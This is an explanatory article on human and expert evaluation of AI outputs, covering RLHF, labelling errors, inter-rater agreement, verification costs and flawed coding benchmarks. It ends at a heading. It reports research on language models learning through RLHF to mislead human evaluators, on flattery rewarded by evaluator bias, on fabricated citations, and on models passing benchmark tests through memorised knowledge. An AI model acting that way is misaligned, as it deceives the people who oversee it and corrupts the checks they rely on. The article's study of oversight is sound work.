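# Expert evaluators for AI: who can check a model's answers, and what the checking costs

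## What do evaluators do, and where does their judgement enter an AI system?

An evaluator is a person who judges the output of an AI model. The output may be an answer to a question, a translation, a legal memo or a piece of code, and the judgement may be a single click. An expert evaluator has professional or research-level knowledge of the field, such as a tax adviser who grades answers about tax. A label is a recorded judgement of one output. The ground truth is the correct judgement of that output, which the label may not match.

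Developers need evaluators because no program can score most of what a language model writes. A computer can run code to see whether it works, or compare a sum with the known total, but it has no such test for a memo on whether a contract is enforceable.

Human judgement enters at three points. In training, developers use evaluators' labels to change the model. In testing, they use evaluators' scores to measure how good a model is or to choose which of two versions to release. Before an answer is used, someone reads it and decides whether to rely on it, as a law partner does with a memo that a junior colleague drafted with a chatbot. A mistake by the partner can harm one client, while a mistake in testing can lead developers to release the weaker version, and a mistake in training can affect answers to thousands of people.

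The same workforce often helps with both training and testing. Anthropic says in the system card it released with its Claude Opus 5 model in 2026 that workers from data platforms do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to make the model misbehave).

### Training on human feedback, step by step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the main technique for using people's preferences to change a model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which predicts which outputs evaluators would approve. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model.

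For example, an employee in the United States who works from home asks a model that can already hold a conversation whether they can deduct the cost of a home office from their federal income tax. The model produces two answers. Answer A is yes, with instructions to claim five dollars per square foot, up to 300 square feet. Answer B is no, because the deduction is for self-employed people. B is correct. The rule in A is real, but it doesn't apply to employees.

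An evaluator reads both and picks one. That choice is the label, and the developer collects many thousands like it. People are far too slow to grade every answer a model produces during training, which is why the reward model has to stand in for them. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward *r*. The standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns two rewards into a predicted preference:

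P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the two answers have equal rewards, the reward model gives A a 50% chance of being chosen, and if A's reward is two points higher, that chance rises to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the evaluators' choices as probable as possible by minimising the loss −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the evaluator's choice.

Now suppose the evaluator knows no tax law and picks A, which looks more useful. If both rewards start at zero, the loss is 0.69. Training raises A's reward and lowers B's, and once A leads by two points the loss has fallen to 0.13. The wrong label does more harm if the reward model already had B correctly ahead by two points. The loss is then 2.13, and the label pushes the rewards about seven times as strongly as a label for B would. The training procedure has no access to the tax code, so it treats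 any conflict between a label and the reward model as the reward model's error.

In the last step, the language model writes new answers to a large set of questions, the reward model scores them, and the scores are used to adjust the language model. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes the adjustment as raising the probability of preferred answers and lowering that of the others. Developers usually add a penalty to keep the model from changing too much. No person needs to read any of these answers. If the reward model has learned to score "yes, and here is how" above "no" in general, the updated model becomes more likely to offer employees the home-office deduction, and perhaps other deductions they cannot take.

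One wrong label among thousands has little effect, but errors made by most evaluators reverse the reward model's ranking. If a share *p* of evaluators choose A in pairs like this one, the loss is smallest when the reward model also predicts *p*, which makes A's lead over B log(p / (1 − p)). If 30% choose A out of carelessness, B still finishes 0.85 points ahead, and the language model still moves towards the correct answer. But A finishes 0.85 points ahead if 70% choose it because it sounds better, and collecting more labels from the same people would only estimate that wrong lead more precisely.

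A real but milder example comes from InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked it what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. Its answer was that nobody could accurately predict the result, followed by a list of the factors involved. The team suspected its own instructions. It had told evaluators to reward humility about what one knows, so they may have favoured answers that hedge, and the reward model may have learned that preference. If so, the case fits a wider pattern. Lambert lists several evaluator biases that can pass into the finished model, including a liking for long answers and for flattery, and a tendency to judge an answer by its opening words.

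The design of the labelling task can multiply an error. To save time, OpenAI had each evaluator rank between four and nine answers to the same question. A ranking of nine answers produces 36 pairs for the reward model, and an evaluator who puts the worst answer first gets eight of those pairs wrong. Most comparisons had only one evaluator because of the cost, so there was usually no second opinion to compare.

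### Formats of judgement

The simplest method is to label each answer right or wrong. This suits questions with a definite answer, and a developer can train a reward model on the labels to predict whether an answer is correct. Evaluators can also mark each step of the reasoning as correct, neutral or incorrect. This is useful for a long tax calculation, for example, where two mistakes may cancel out and leave the right total.

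Pairwise preference, the format in the example above, is the usual one for RLHF. Lambert explains that it is used partly because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. On some forms, evaluators also rate how strong their preference is, on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though developers commonly reduce this to a plain A or B before training. The preferred answer need not be correct, which matters a good deal for expert work. An evaluator who sees two wrong answers about the home office still picks the less bad one, and the label does not record that both were wrong.

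Scores avoid that problem, since each answer gets its own. The InstructGPT evaluators gave every answer an overall mark from 1 to 7 and ticked yes or no to questions such as whether it contained invented facts or harmful advice, before ranking the set. A single overall mark is hard to interpret because two people may give a 4 for different reasons. A rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring an output, deals with this by splitting up the mark. Lambert reprints a rubric with ten criteria for a request that a museum curator suggest five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. Some criteria are hard rules (exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period) and others are looser principles such as clarity. Another scheme in the book gives each criterion a weight from 1 to 5 and subtracts a point or two for common mistakes.

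A rubric for the tax question might give five points for stating that an ordinary employee cannot take the deduction, give two for explaining who can, and subtract two for quoting the square-foot rate as if it applied to this user. Writing the rubric takes much more knowledge of tax than applying it, so the person or automated judge that scores with it need not have the writer's expertise.

The most detailed format is a written critique, such as "This is the rule for self-employed people, and the user is an employee." A critique identifies the error, so another person can look up the rule and confirm it, which nobody can do with only a score of 3 out of 7. Lambert notes that collecting critiques is a more complicated process.

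### Measuring agreement

For many outputs, no ground truth is available, so developers often check whether independent judges reach the same verdict. This is called inter-rater agreement, and the simplest measure of it is the percentage of outputs on which two judges agree. That percentage overstates how reliable the judges are, because two people who decided by tossing coins would also agree some of the time.

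Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p_o* is the agreement observed and *p_e* the agreement to expect by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose two judges sort 100 answers into good and bad:

| | Judge 2: good | Judge 2: bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1: good** | 40 | 10 |
| **Judge 1: bad** | 10 | 40 |

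They agree on 80 of the 100. Each calls half of the answers good, so by chance both would say "good" 25% of the time and both would say "bad" another 25%, which makes *p_e* 50%. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

The correction matters most when one verdict is rare. If each judge calls 90 of 100 answers good, and they agree on 80 of those but never agree that an answer is bad, raw agreement is still 80%. But chance agreement is now 82%, so kappa is slightly below zero. These judges can't be relied on to find bad answers, even though that may be the whole reason for hiring them.

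The InstructGPT evaluators who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, without correcting for chance. If each comparison were a choice between two answers, with 50% agreement by chance, kappa would be about 0.45. This conversion is rough because the evaluators could also record ties. The reward model predicted evaluators' choices about as often as the evaluators agreed with one another. It was right 72.4% of the time for evaluators whose labels it had been trained on and 69.6% of the time for others.

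Agreement is also different from accuracy. Two people who know no tax law agree completely if they both pick answer A, and adding a tax adviser who picks B lowers the agreement figure. High agreement among evaluators is reassuring only if there is a separate reason to think they can recognise a correct answer.

### From general contractors to paid professionals

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to evaluate InstructGPT's answers, through the freelance site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI, which recruits people to write and judge material for AI developers. It chose them for how well they spotted sensitive content, ranked answers as the researchers did, and wrote replies to delicate requests, not for knowledge of any field. Of the 19 who answered a survey, most had an undergraduate or master's degree and none had a doctorate. Ouyang and colleagues generally told them to skip items they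 lacked the expertise for, which was workable when customers mostly wanted stories, summaries and lists of ideas.

By the time Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, the best models were writing more reliable answers than people on all but the most niche topics. Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model* described a shrinking market for ordinary written examples and a growing demand for specialists. One reason for the change, according to 科技迷M's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), is that chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much real work. AI companies responded by paying professionals to write strict, detailed criteria for a job well done. Mercor, one of the newer data vendors, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Such platforms also place lawyers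 with AI developers, at advertised rates of up to $400 an hour according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

Some evaluators still do general work. One Mercor worker in the Chinese feature, a former journalist, first spent hours at a time writing model answers and criteria. On her next project, she rated chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions, much as the contractors did in 2022.

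### Recruiting experts and scalable oversight

Hiring people who know more is one response to outputs that ordinary evaluators cannot judge. Most research on the problem is called scalable oversight, which covers methods for judging AI outputs well when unaided people lack the knowledge or the time. In the recorded talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike uses the term for finding ways to have AI help people evaluate what AI is doing. The argument is that models take on harder tasks as they improve, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not rise with them. Once the tasks become too hard for people to evaluate reliably, RLHF should begin to fail. Leike's example is a model that writes an entire code base. A person reading it will miss subtle bugs, but if a second model points to a suspicious line, the person can check that line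 fairly easily.

The most direct alternative is to recruit experts, which changes the evaluator and leaves the rest of the process as it was. A tax adviser spots the fault in answer A without assistance, so the developer doesn't need to know when to trust an assisting model, which Leike regards as a core open problem. But recruitment moves the crossing point only as far as the best available specialist can judge in the hours somebody will pay for. A large code base may be too long for an expert programmer to check line by line, and a list of suspected bugs is as useful to that programmer as to anyone else.

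Researchers on scalable oversight also need experts to test their methods. In one kind of test, called sandwiching, non-experts judge a task with the method's help, and researchers compare their verdicts with those of experts. Leike points out that this limits the tests to tasks that have human experts we can trust.

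## Does a judge need domain knowledge to tell a good answer from a bad one?

Sandwiching experiments treat the expert's verdict as correct, and so does a developer who pays a tax adviser to grade answers about tax. The argument for doing so concerns what happens in training when the judges don't know the field:

1. Training makes a model produce more of whatever its judges approve.
2. Judges who don't know the field go by qualities they can see, such as fluency, length and confidence.
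3. Some answers have all of those qualities and still contain errors that only a person who knows the field would notice.
4. So when the judges don't know the field, training rewards those errors.

The wrong answer about the home office, for example, was clear and specific, and it told the employee what they hoped to hear.

This is a reason to hire tax advisers only if they would catch such errors with the time and attention a labelling job allows.

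### How closely training follows the judges

In RLHF, as the tax example showed, a mistake that most evaluators share becomes part of what the reward model rewards.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often evaluators approved a model's wrong answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They hired 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and gave them up to three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage. Ten students who could program in Python had up to ten minutes to judge each computer program. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers counted only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

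| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with labels from the same kind of task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with general preferences from chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with two simple tests as the reward | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the model was trained, the evaluators approved more than half of its wrong answers to reading questions. They were no less diligent than before, using the full three minutes both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). When the researchers instead trained a model with the ground truth as the reward, evaluators approved its wrong answers far less often, which suggests that flaws in the original reward caused much of the increase in mistaken approvals.

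These figures support the claim that training reinforces the answers evaluators approve, including those they approve by mistake. They don't show whether experts would have done better, because Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' skill. The models were also small and dated from 2023.

### What people go by when they don't know the field

Medicine has the most direct evidence, since researchers can easily find both doctors and patients to rate the same answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer 150 questions that doctors had also answered on an online health service. Four physicians graded the model's answers for accuracy, and 44% went into a low-accuracy group because most of their grades were "maybe" or worse.

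About 100 members of the public then rated a selection of answers without knowing who had written them. On average, they found the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers and were about as inclined to follow the advice. In a separate test, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time. Their confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

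Length does not explain these results, since the answers averaged between 40 and 47 words in every group, and neither word count nor a standard readability score differed significantly. People did rate the AI answers slightly easier to understand, at about 4.5 out of 5 against 4.3 for the doctors' answers. The doctors had written quick forum replies, some with typing errors, so a language model did not need to write especially well to match them.

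A more recent comparison, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 30 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, giving ChatGPT the best scores for accuracy, completeness and conveying the right degree of urgency, and judging its answers the least likely to cause harm. The laypeople rated all three models well and hardly distinguished between them.

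The two groups rated different things, which limits the comparison. Physicians scored accuracy and potential harm, while laypeople scored how easy an answer was to understand, how easy it was to act on and how much they trusted it. Laypeople might have noticed differences in accuracy if the researchers had asked about them. The physicians also flagged almost no invented facts, so the test contained few gross errors for laypeople to miss.

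Two smaller studies found similarly flat ratings from laypeople. In *Exploring ChatGPT effectiveness in addressing direct patient queries on colorectal cancer screening*, ten patients called every answer trustworthy, while the experts' average accuracy scores ranged from 3.7 to 4.3 across scenarios. In *Evaluating large language models in pediatric fever management*, doctors gave several chatbots higher marks for accuracy than for qualities such as practicality. The scores from patients' relatives did not differ significantly between qualities, so each relative may have scored them all from a single overall impression.

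Flat ratings are a milder problem than argued. If judges can't tell an accurate answer from an inaccurate one, their labels contain no information about accuracy, so training on those labels doesn't correct errors. It rewards errors only if judges also find the wrong answers more pleasing.

Suppose evaluators ignore correctness and pick the more readable of two answers 80% of the time. If the wrong answer is more readable in half the pairs, it wins half the comparisons, so right and wrong answers get the same reward on average. If it is more readable in 70% of the pairs, it wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62% of them. A reward model that matched that rate would score wrong answers about half a point higher than right ones.

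The wrong answer is probably the more pleasing one more often in some fields than in others. In tax, people would rather hear "yes, you can claim it" than "no". In medicine, the evidence is mixed. Afolabi and colleagues found that the more accurate and complete physicians judged ChatGPT's answers to be, the harder laypeople found them to understand. With Gemini, though, laypeople put more trust in the answers that physicians rated as more accurate. A review of health chatbots, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, reports that higher empathy ratings sometimes went with less agreement with the scientific consensus and more potential for harm.

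Some evidence also suggests that a judge may not need domain knowledge. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, patients and physicians most often chose the same system as best (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and the same system as worst (Google Search). The physicians' ratings were unreliable. On a scale from 0 (no consistency between raters) to 1 (perfect consistency), a single physician's rating scored 0.109, and the average of five physicians scored 0.379. A developer who wanted to rank these systems could have asked the patients. Relying on patients would be riskier if the systems all wrote equally well and differed only in how often they recommended the wrong dose.

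### Errors that only an expert notices

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists ask a small open model questions about papers the scientists had written. One question was about "BVI noise". BVI stands for blade–vortex interaction, a source of helicopter noise, but the model expanded it as "boundary value problem" and based its explanation on that. The explanation was consistent with the mistake, so a reader who didn't know the abbreviation would have had no reason to doubt it.

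Other faults in the same study took no scientific training to spot. When a scientist asked how diffractive optics are made, the model described their properties and uses. The answer was mostly true, but any careful reader could have seen that it didn't answer the question. How much an evaluator's lack of expertise matters therefore depends on the proportion of faults that take expertise to spot, which will differ from task to task.

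In translation, the classic comparison of experts with crowd workers is *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), by Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google. Professional translators, who could see whole documents, marked individual errors in translations by the leading systems from a 2020 competition. Their ranking of the systems differed substantially from the crowd workers' ranking, and they clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. The study tested a more careful method as well as more knowledgeable judges.

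In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), three doctors with 1, 4 and 23 years of experience compared answers to 70 questions about medicines. The questions had been sent to a German hospital's drug information service, nearly all of them by doctors. Each had one answer from the service's physicians and one from ChatGPT 3.5, already an old model, and the three doctors didn't know which was which. They almost always agreed on which answer was better, usually the physicians'. But they agreed poorly about factual errors, which they reported in 46%, 33% and 56% of the chatbot's answers, from the least to the most experienced doctor.

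So a junior doctor may be good enough to choose between two answers when one is much better, and still be unreliable at identifying what is wrong with either. This is a problem for pairwise preference labels, which record only the choice. As models improve, the gap between two answers will often be smaller, and the choice may depend on errors that these doctors could not agree on. The study can't show how much experience a judge needs. It had only one doctor at each level, and the least experienced reported more errors than the one with four years' experience, possibly because one of them was stricter.

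*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes a test in law, with a language model in place of the non-expert judge. Several models sat the written part of an exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal, and the exam committee and GPT-4o each marked their answers. GPT-4o was given the marking criteria and a correct legal analysis. Its marks for style and language were close to the committee's, but it marked the use of legal provisions and the logic of the argument far more generously. Even with the correct analysis, it overlooked many of the weaknesses that the committee listed. GPT-4o is an old model, though, and a layperson might make different mistakes.

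Only a few people can judge answers to the most specialized questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) two research questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Those papers had not yet been published, so the agents could not have found the answers online. The agents did all the engineering and wrote up their results, but the researchers who had conducted the original studies rejected both of the agents' papers.

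Those authors had already spent months on the same questions, an advantage that even another researcher in the field would lack. They may also have favoured their own approach. Because the study includes no verdicts from outsiders on the same papers, it can't show that a less specialised reader would have accepted them. It is good evidence that finished engineering does not guarantee sound research, but weaker evidence that only an expert could recognise the flaws.

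### Knowledge, time and care

An evaluator may approve a wrong answer because they lack the knowledge to see the error, ran out of time, or were not paying attention. The label is the same in each case, but hiring a specialist fixes only a lack of knowledge.

In the reading task that Wen and colleagues used, evaluators mainly lacked time. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which most people need a quarter of an hour to read. The evaluators had three minutes, and a professor of literature would have had much the same difficulty in that time. The ground truth came from groups of three to five readers who had no time limit and no special knowledge beyond the passage.

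Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, come closest to separating knowledge from care. They had people and models sort political texts by written rules, for example by whether a speech at the United Nations treats climate change as a security issue. Five specialists with doctorates and relevant research experience labelled texts from two such tasks. So did the three authors, who are doctoral students in politics and public policy but not specialists in those topics, as well as paid online workers and 13 language models. Each task had 20 texts: the ten on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. This is how often each group gave the same label as a specialist:

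| | Clear texts | Contested texts |
|---|---|---|
| Other specialists | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| Doctoral students | 90.0% | 55.5% |
| Language models | 89.5% | 56.4% |
| Online workers | 68.3% | 65.8% |

On the clear texts, the doctoral students came within about three points of the specialists' agreement with one another, while the online workers were 25 points below it. Specialist knowledge can explain only the small gap. How carefully each group worked probably explains much of the large gap, though the students also had years of general training in the subject and, because the study was their own, a strong interest in doing the work properly.

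The contested texts show that evaluators also disagree when a question has no clear answer. Two specialists choosing between just two labels agreed only 60% of the time. The online workers matched the specialists slightly more often than the specialists matched each other, but with so few texts, the difference is probably due to chance. On a different task, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules to define the categories better and explain how to label mixed cases. Agreement among the three students, corrected for chance, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, even though they knew no more about politics than before.

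The task was to classify texts written by people, not to judge whether they were correct, so the results apply best to AI evaluation when a rubric has turned the judgement into explicit rules. With a rubric, an attentive person can check whether an answer about the home office deduction says that employees can't take it. Without the rubric, that person may not know that the answer should say so.

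Learning to apply some rules takes a long time. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, taught 24 linguistics students a theory of how speakers express opinions and feelings. After a semester of lessons, homework and practice, the students still did not reach high agreement when they labelled sentences from TED talks. This may be near the worst case, because few if any were native speakers of English and the categories are known to be hard to tell apart. The reference labels came from one senior researcher, so the study did not measure how well two experienced linguists would agree.

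The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt holds that most labelling needs sound judgement more than expertise. The clear political texts fit that view, but the BVI answer does not, because a reader can't work out what the abbreviation stands for from the text alone. A non-expert could find out with an hour and a search engine, so extra time can sometimes replace knowledge. Experiments with assisted non-experts test the limits of this.

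### When expert judgement is reliable

Experts are better at some things in their field than others. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) summarises two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out in 2009. The environment must be regular enough for someone to learn its patterns, and the expert must have practised in it for a long time with feedback. A doctor who prescribes a common drug learns fairly soon whether it worked, but someone who forecasts politics decades ahead may never find out which of their habits of thought were sound. The paper cites research in which experts did badly at long-range political prediction.

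They suggest that diagnosis, legal reasoning, financial risk assessment and intelligence analysis all arguably contain tasks that meet the conditions. Their company, Forum AI, builds evaluations from expert judgement, so it benefits if more fields qualify. Intelligence analysis seems a doubtful case, since many assessments concern events that never happen or that nobody can later confirm. Whether the conditions are met also varies within a profession. A lawyer who drafts contracts finds out when a clause causes a dispute, but may wait years to learn whether advice on an untested statute was right.

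Judging a model's output is also difficult because experts have mostly practised on work by people. A scientist who reads colleagues' papers learns to look for weak controls and overstated conclusions. Colleagues seldom invent references, so the scientist has had little reason to learn to check that references exist. Labelling may not teach evaluators to check either, if they never learn which of their labels were wrong.

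In the second part of a study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, ten scientists with 10 to 45 years of research experience wrote questions about their own papers. In two-hour sessions, they then read the model's answers for the first time and said aloud what they thought of them. All ten caught places where the answers got a paper wrong, and eight noticed that the model had missed the main point. But only one deliberately checked the citations. The few others who found citation errors did so by accident, as when one scientist noticed that their own name was wrong.

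The scientists then went through the answers again with a list of questions about specific kinds of error. This time, with no more scientific knowledge than before, five of the ten found fabricated citation details according to the study's text, or eight according to its table. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists had missed these errors because they didn't know that models commonly invent citations, and because checking bibliographic details is a burden in a timed session.

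The list's success fits an older finding that Goldfarb and colleagues also discuss. From the 1950s onwards, psychologists found that simple mechanical rules often made better predictions than unaided clinicians. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that expertise is most reliable when experts turn it into explicit procedures. Such a procedure also shows which parts of the job need the expert. Checking whether a cited paper exists requires a library catalogue but no knowledge of acoustics, so a developer can give that check to a program or a careful assistant and save the scientist's two hours for mistakes like the one about BVI.

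## Why are some answers quick to check and others slow?

Anyone with a library catalogue can find out in a minute whether a cited paper exists, but a specialist may need a day to judge whether the paper's experiment was sound. The checking cost of an output is the time and money needed to reach a verdict of a given reliability. This cost varies from task to task far more than experts' hourly rates do.

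### The checking-to-producing ratio

One way to compare tasks is to divide the time it takes to check an answer by the time it takes a person to produce one:

ratio = time to check / time to produce

If the ratio is well below 1, checking an answer takes much less time than producing it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), gives examples across the range of ratios. The times below are rough guesses, but the tasks differ so widely that the imprecision doesn't matter much.

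| Task | Time to produce | Time to check | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a sudoku | 30 minutes | 1 minute | 0.03 |
| Add two 900-digit numbers by hand | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 |
| Write an essay full of factual claims | 2 hours | 20 hours | 10 |
| Propose a new diet | 10 seconds | 5 years | 16 million |

Solving a sudoku means trying digits and backing out of dead ends, but checking a solution only means confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once. Checking the sum mostly means adding the numbers again. The essay's ratio follows Brandolini's law, a half-joking rule that refuting nonsense takes about ten times as much energy as producing it. Anybody can recommend the diet of only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it makes people healthier.

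Each ratio depends on how reliable the check must be. Someone who checks only the last digit of the sum finishes in a second but misses a mistake in any other digit. The ratio also depends on who is checking. Wei points out that engineers need years to build a website like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly tell whether it works. That is true of features like uploading a photo, but a layperson can't tell whether the site stores passwords safely. Companies pay security engineers to check that.

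A language model cuts the producing time and leaves the checking time as it was. If a model writes the essay in a minute, the fact-checker still needs 20 hours, and the ratio rises from 10 to 1,200. To see whether the model saves any work, it makes more sense to compare the checking time with the time a person would have needed to write the answer. Suppose a lawyer takes *P* hours to write a memo and *C* hours to check one. The model's memo is right with probability *q*, and the lawyer writes a new one whenever it is wrong. The expected time is

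C + (1 − q)P

which is less than *P* when *C/P* is less than *q*. If the lawyer needs ten hours to write and four to check, a model that is right 70% of the time cuts the job to seven hours. A model that is right only 30% of the time raises it to eleven. The sum assumes that the lawyer's check never misses an error, so a hastier check would make the model look more useful than it is.

Checking professional work often takes a fairly small fraction of the time needed to produce it. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, experts needed about seven hours to produce a piece of work and about one hour to compare two versions. However, picking the better version is easier than confirming that it has no mistakes.

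### Five properties of an easily verified task

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees which answers are good.
2. Speed: a verdict takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: it is possible to check many answers at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict closely tracks the quality of the answer.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank answers to the same problem, not just pass or fail them.

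The problem of finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a fixed size has all five properties. A program can measure a proposed arrangement instantly, nobody disputes the measurement, and a smaller outer hexagon is a better answer. Google's AlphaEvolve system has produced new mathematical results on problems of this kind using what Wei calls a clever form of guess-and-check.

Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, because a model in reinforcement learning improves by having its answers checked, and quick, accurate checks allow more improvement in the same time. Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Most popular AI benchmarks have objectively correct answers that can be checked quickly, in large numbers and with little error. They usually don't grade how good each answer is, but a developer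 can make up for that by averaging passes and fails over many problems. Averaging only helps once the model solves some of the problems, because if it fails them all, the results don't show which failures came close.

Four kinds of expert work compare roughly like this:

| | Proof | Contract | Diagnosis | Research proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes: each step follows or it doesn't | In part: lawyers may agree that a clause is void but not that a risk is worth taking | Usually, once a test or the course of the illness settles it | No: good researchers disagree about what is worth trying |
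| Speed | Often quick by computer, months or years by referee | Hours to read, and perhaps years before a court rules on a clause | Minutes for some tests, months for some illnesses | Hours to read, years to carry out |
| Scale | Yes with computers, no with referees | Only for standard clauses | Only for past cases with known outcomes | No |
| Low noise | Yes for correctness, no for importance | No: a bad clause may never cause a dispute | In part: some patients recover after the wrong treatment | No: a good idea can fail through bad luck |
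| Continuous reward | No: a proof with a gap is not a proof | In part: a lawyer can rank drafts by the risk to the client | Yes, if the answer gives a probability for each illness | In part: reviewers can give scores, but the scores often differ |

A developer training a model on proofs can have a computer check most of the answers. Computers can't do the same for contracts and research proposals, and experts' verdicts in those fields are slow and inconsistent. So developers tend to need expert evaluators most for the tasks that experts find hardest to judge.

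### Preparing the check in advance

Some of these entries change if someone does the hard part of the checking beforehand. Wei's simplest example is a competition math problem, where anyone with the answer key can mark a final answer. Reading a stranger's program to see whether it is correct is tedious, but running it on a good set of test cases gives a result at once, and the programming-exercise site Leetcode marks solutions this way. Preparation doesn't always remove the need to look things up. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones helps, but someone still has to look up a name that isn't on the list, because it may be right.

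Preparing a check takes time once and shortens the review of every answer. If an expert needs *F* hours to prepare a check, *C* hours to judge an answer without it and *c* hours with it, the expert recovers the preparation time after F / (C − c) answers. An expert who spends 20 hours writing tests that replace a two-hour reading recovers that time after about ten answers. A lawyer who reviews only one memo would not recover 20 hours of preparation, but in training, a model may try the same problem thousands of times, and reading 10,000 attempts at two hours each would take 20,000 hours.

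The expert has already put their knowledge into the answer key, the tests or the rubric, so a mistake in any of these affects every answer checked with it.

### Software tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard benchmark for AI programmers after its release in 2024, had mistakes of this kind even though experts had reviewed it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark works and what went wrong. Each problem comes from a real bug report or feature request in an open-source Python project. The model is given the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests determine whether the model's fix passes. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the fix is in, while others check that the rest of the software still works.

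The original version, from 2023, had many faulty tests. OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of its problems, with three engineers working independently on each, and in 2024 published the 500 that survived. It later audited 138 of those 500, choosing problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems:

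| Flaw | Share of audited problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details of one particular solution | 35.5% |
| Tests demand features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, the model had to make a diagram tool read the type labels that programmers attach to variables. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Another problem came from a change that had repaired three separate faults in a mathematical function, and its tests checked all three although the description covered only one.

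OpenAI looked only at problems that a model kept failing, so the 59.4% flaw rate overstates the rate for the whole benchmark. The flaws it found affect about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. That is still a lot, given that three engineers had approved each problem. A reviewer who has just read the original fix may not question its function name because the name seems natural.

The flawed tests also rewarded knowledge from training rather than programming skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required an option called `edit_only` that the description never asked for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced that option, which it had evidently learned in training. A better programmer without that kind of knowledge would fail such a problem.

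OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation. By then, models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on the 731 public tasks. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, models must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

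Some of the Pro tests were too lenient and let incomplete fixes through. Five engineers reviewed each suspect task, and for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the fault they chose most often. When AI agents inspected the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, the figure was 4.1%. Lenient tests are harder to notice than strict ones because somebody usually complains when a test rejects good work, but few people investigate a pass.

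### What a proof checker settles

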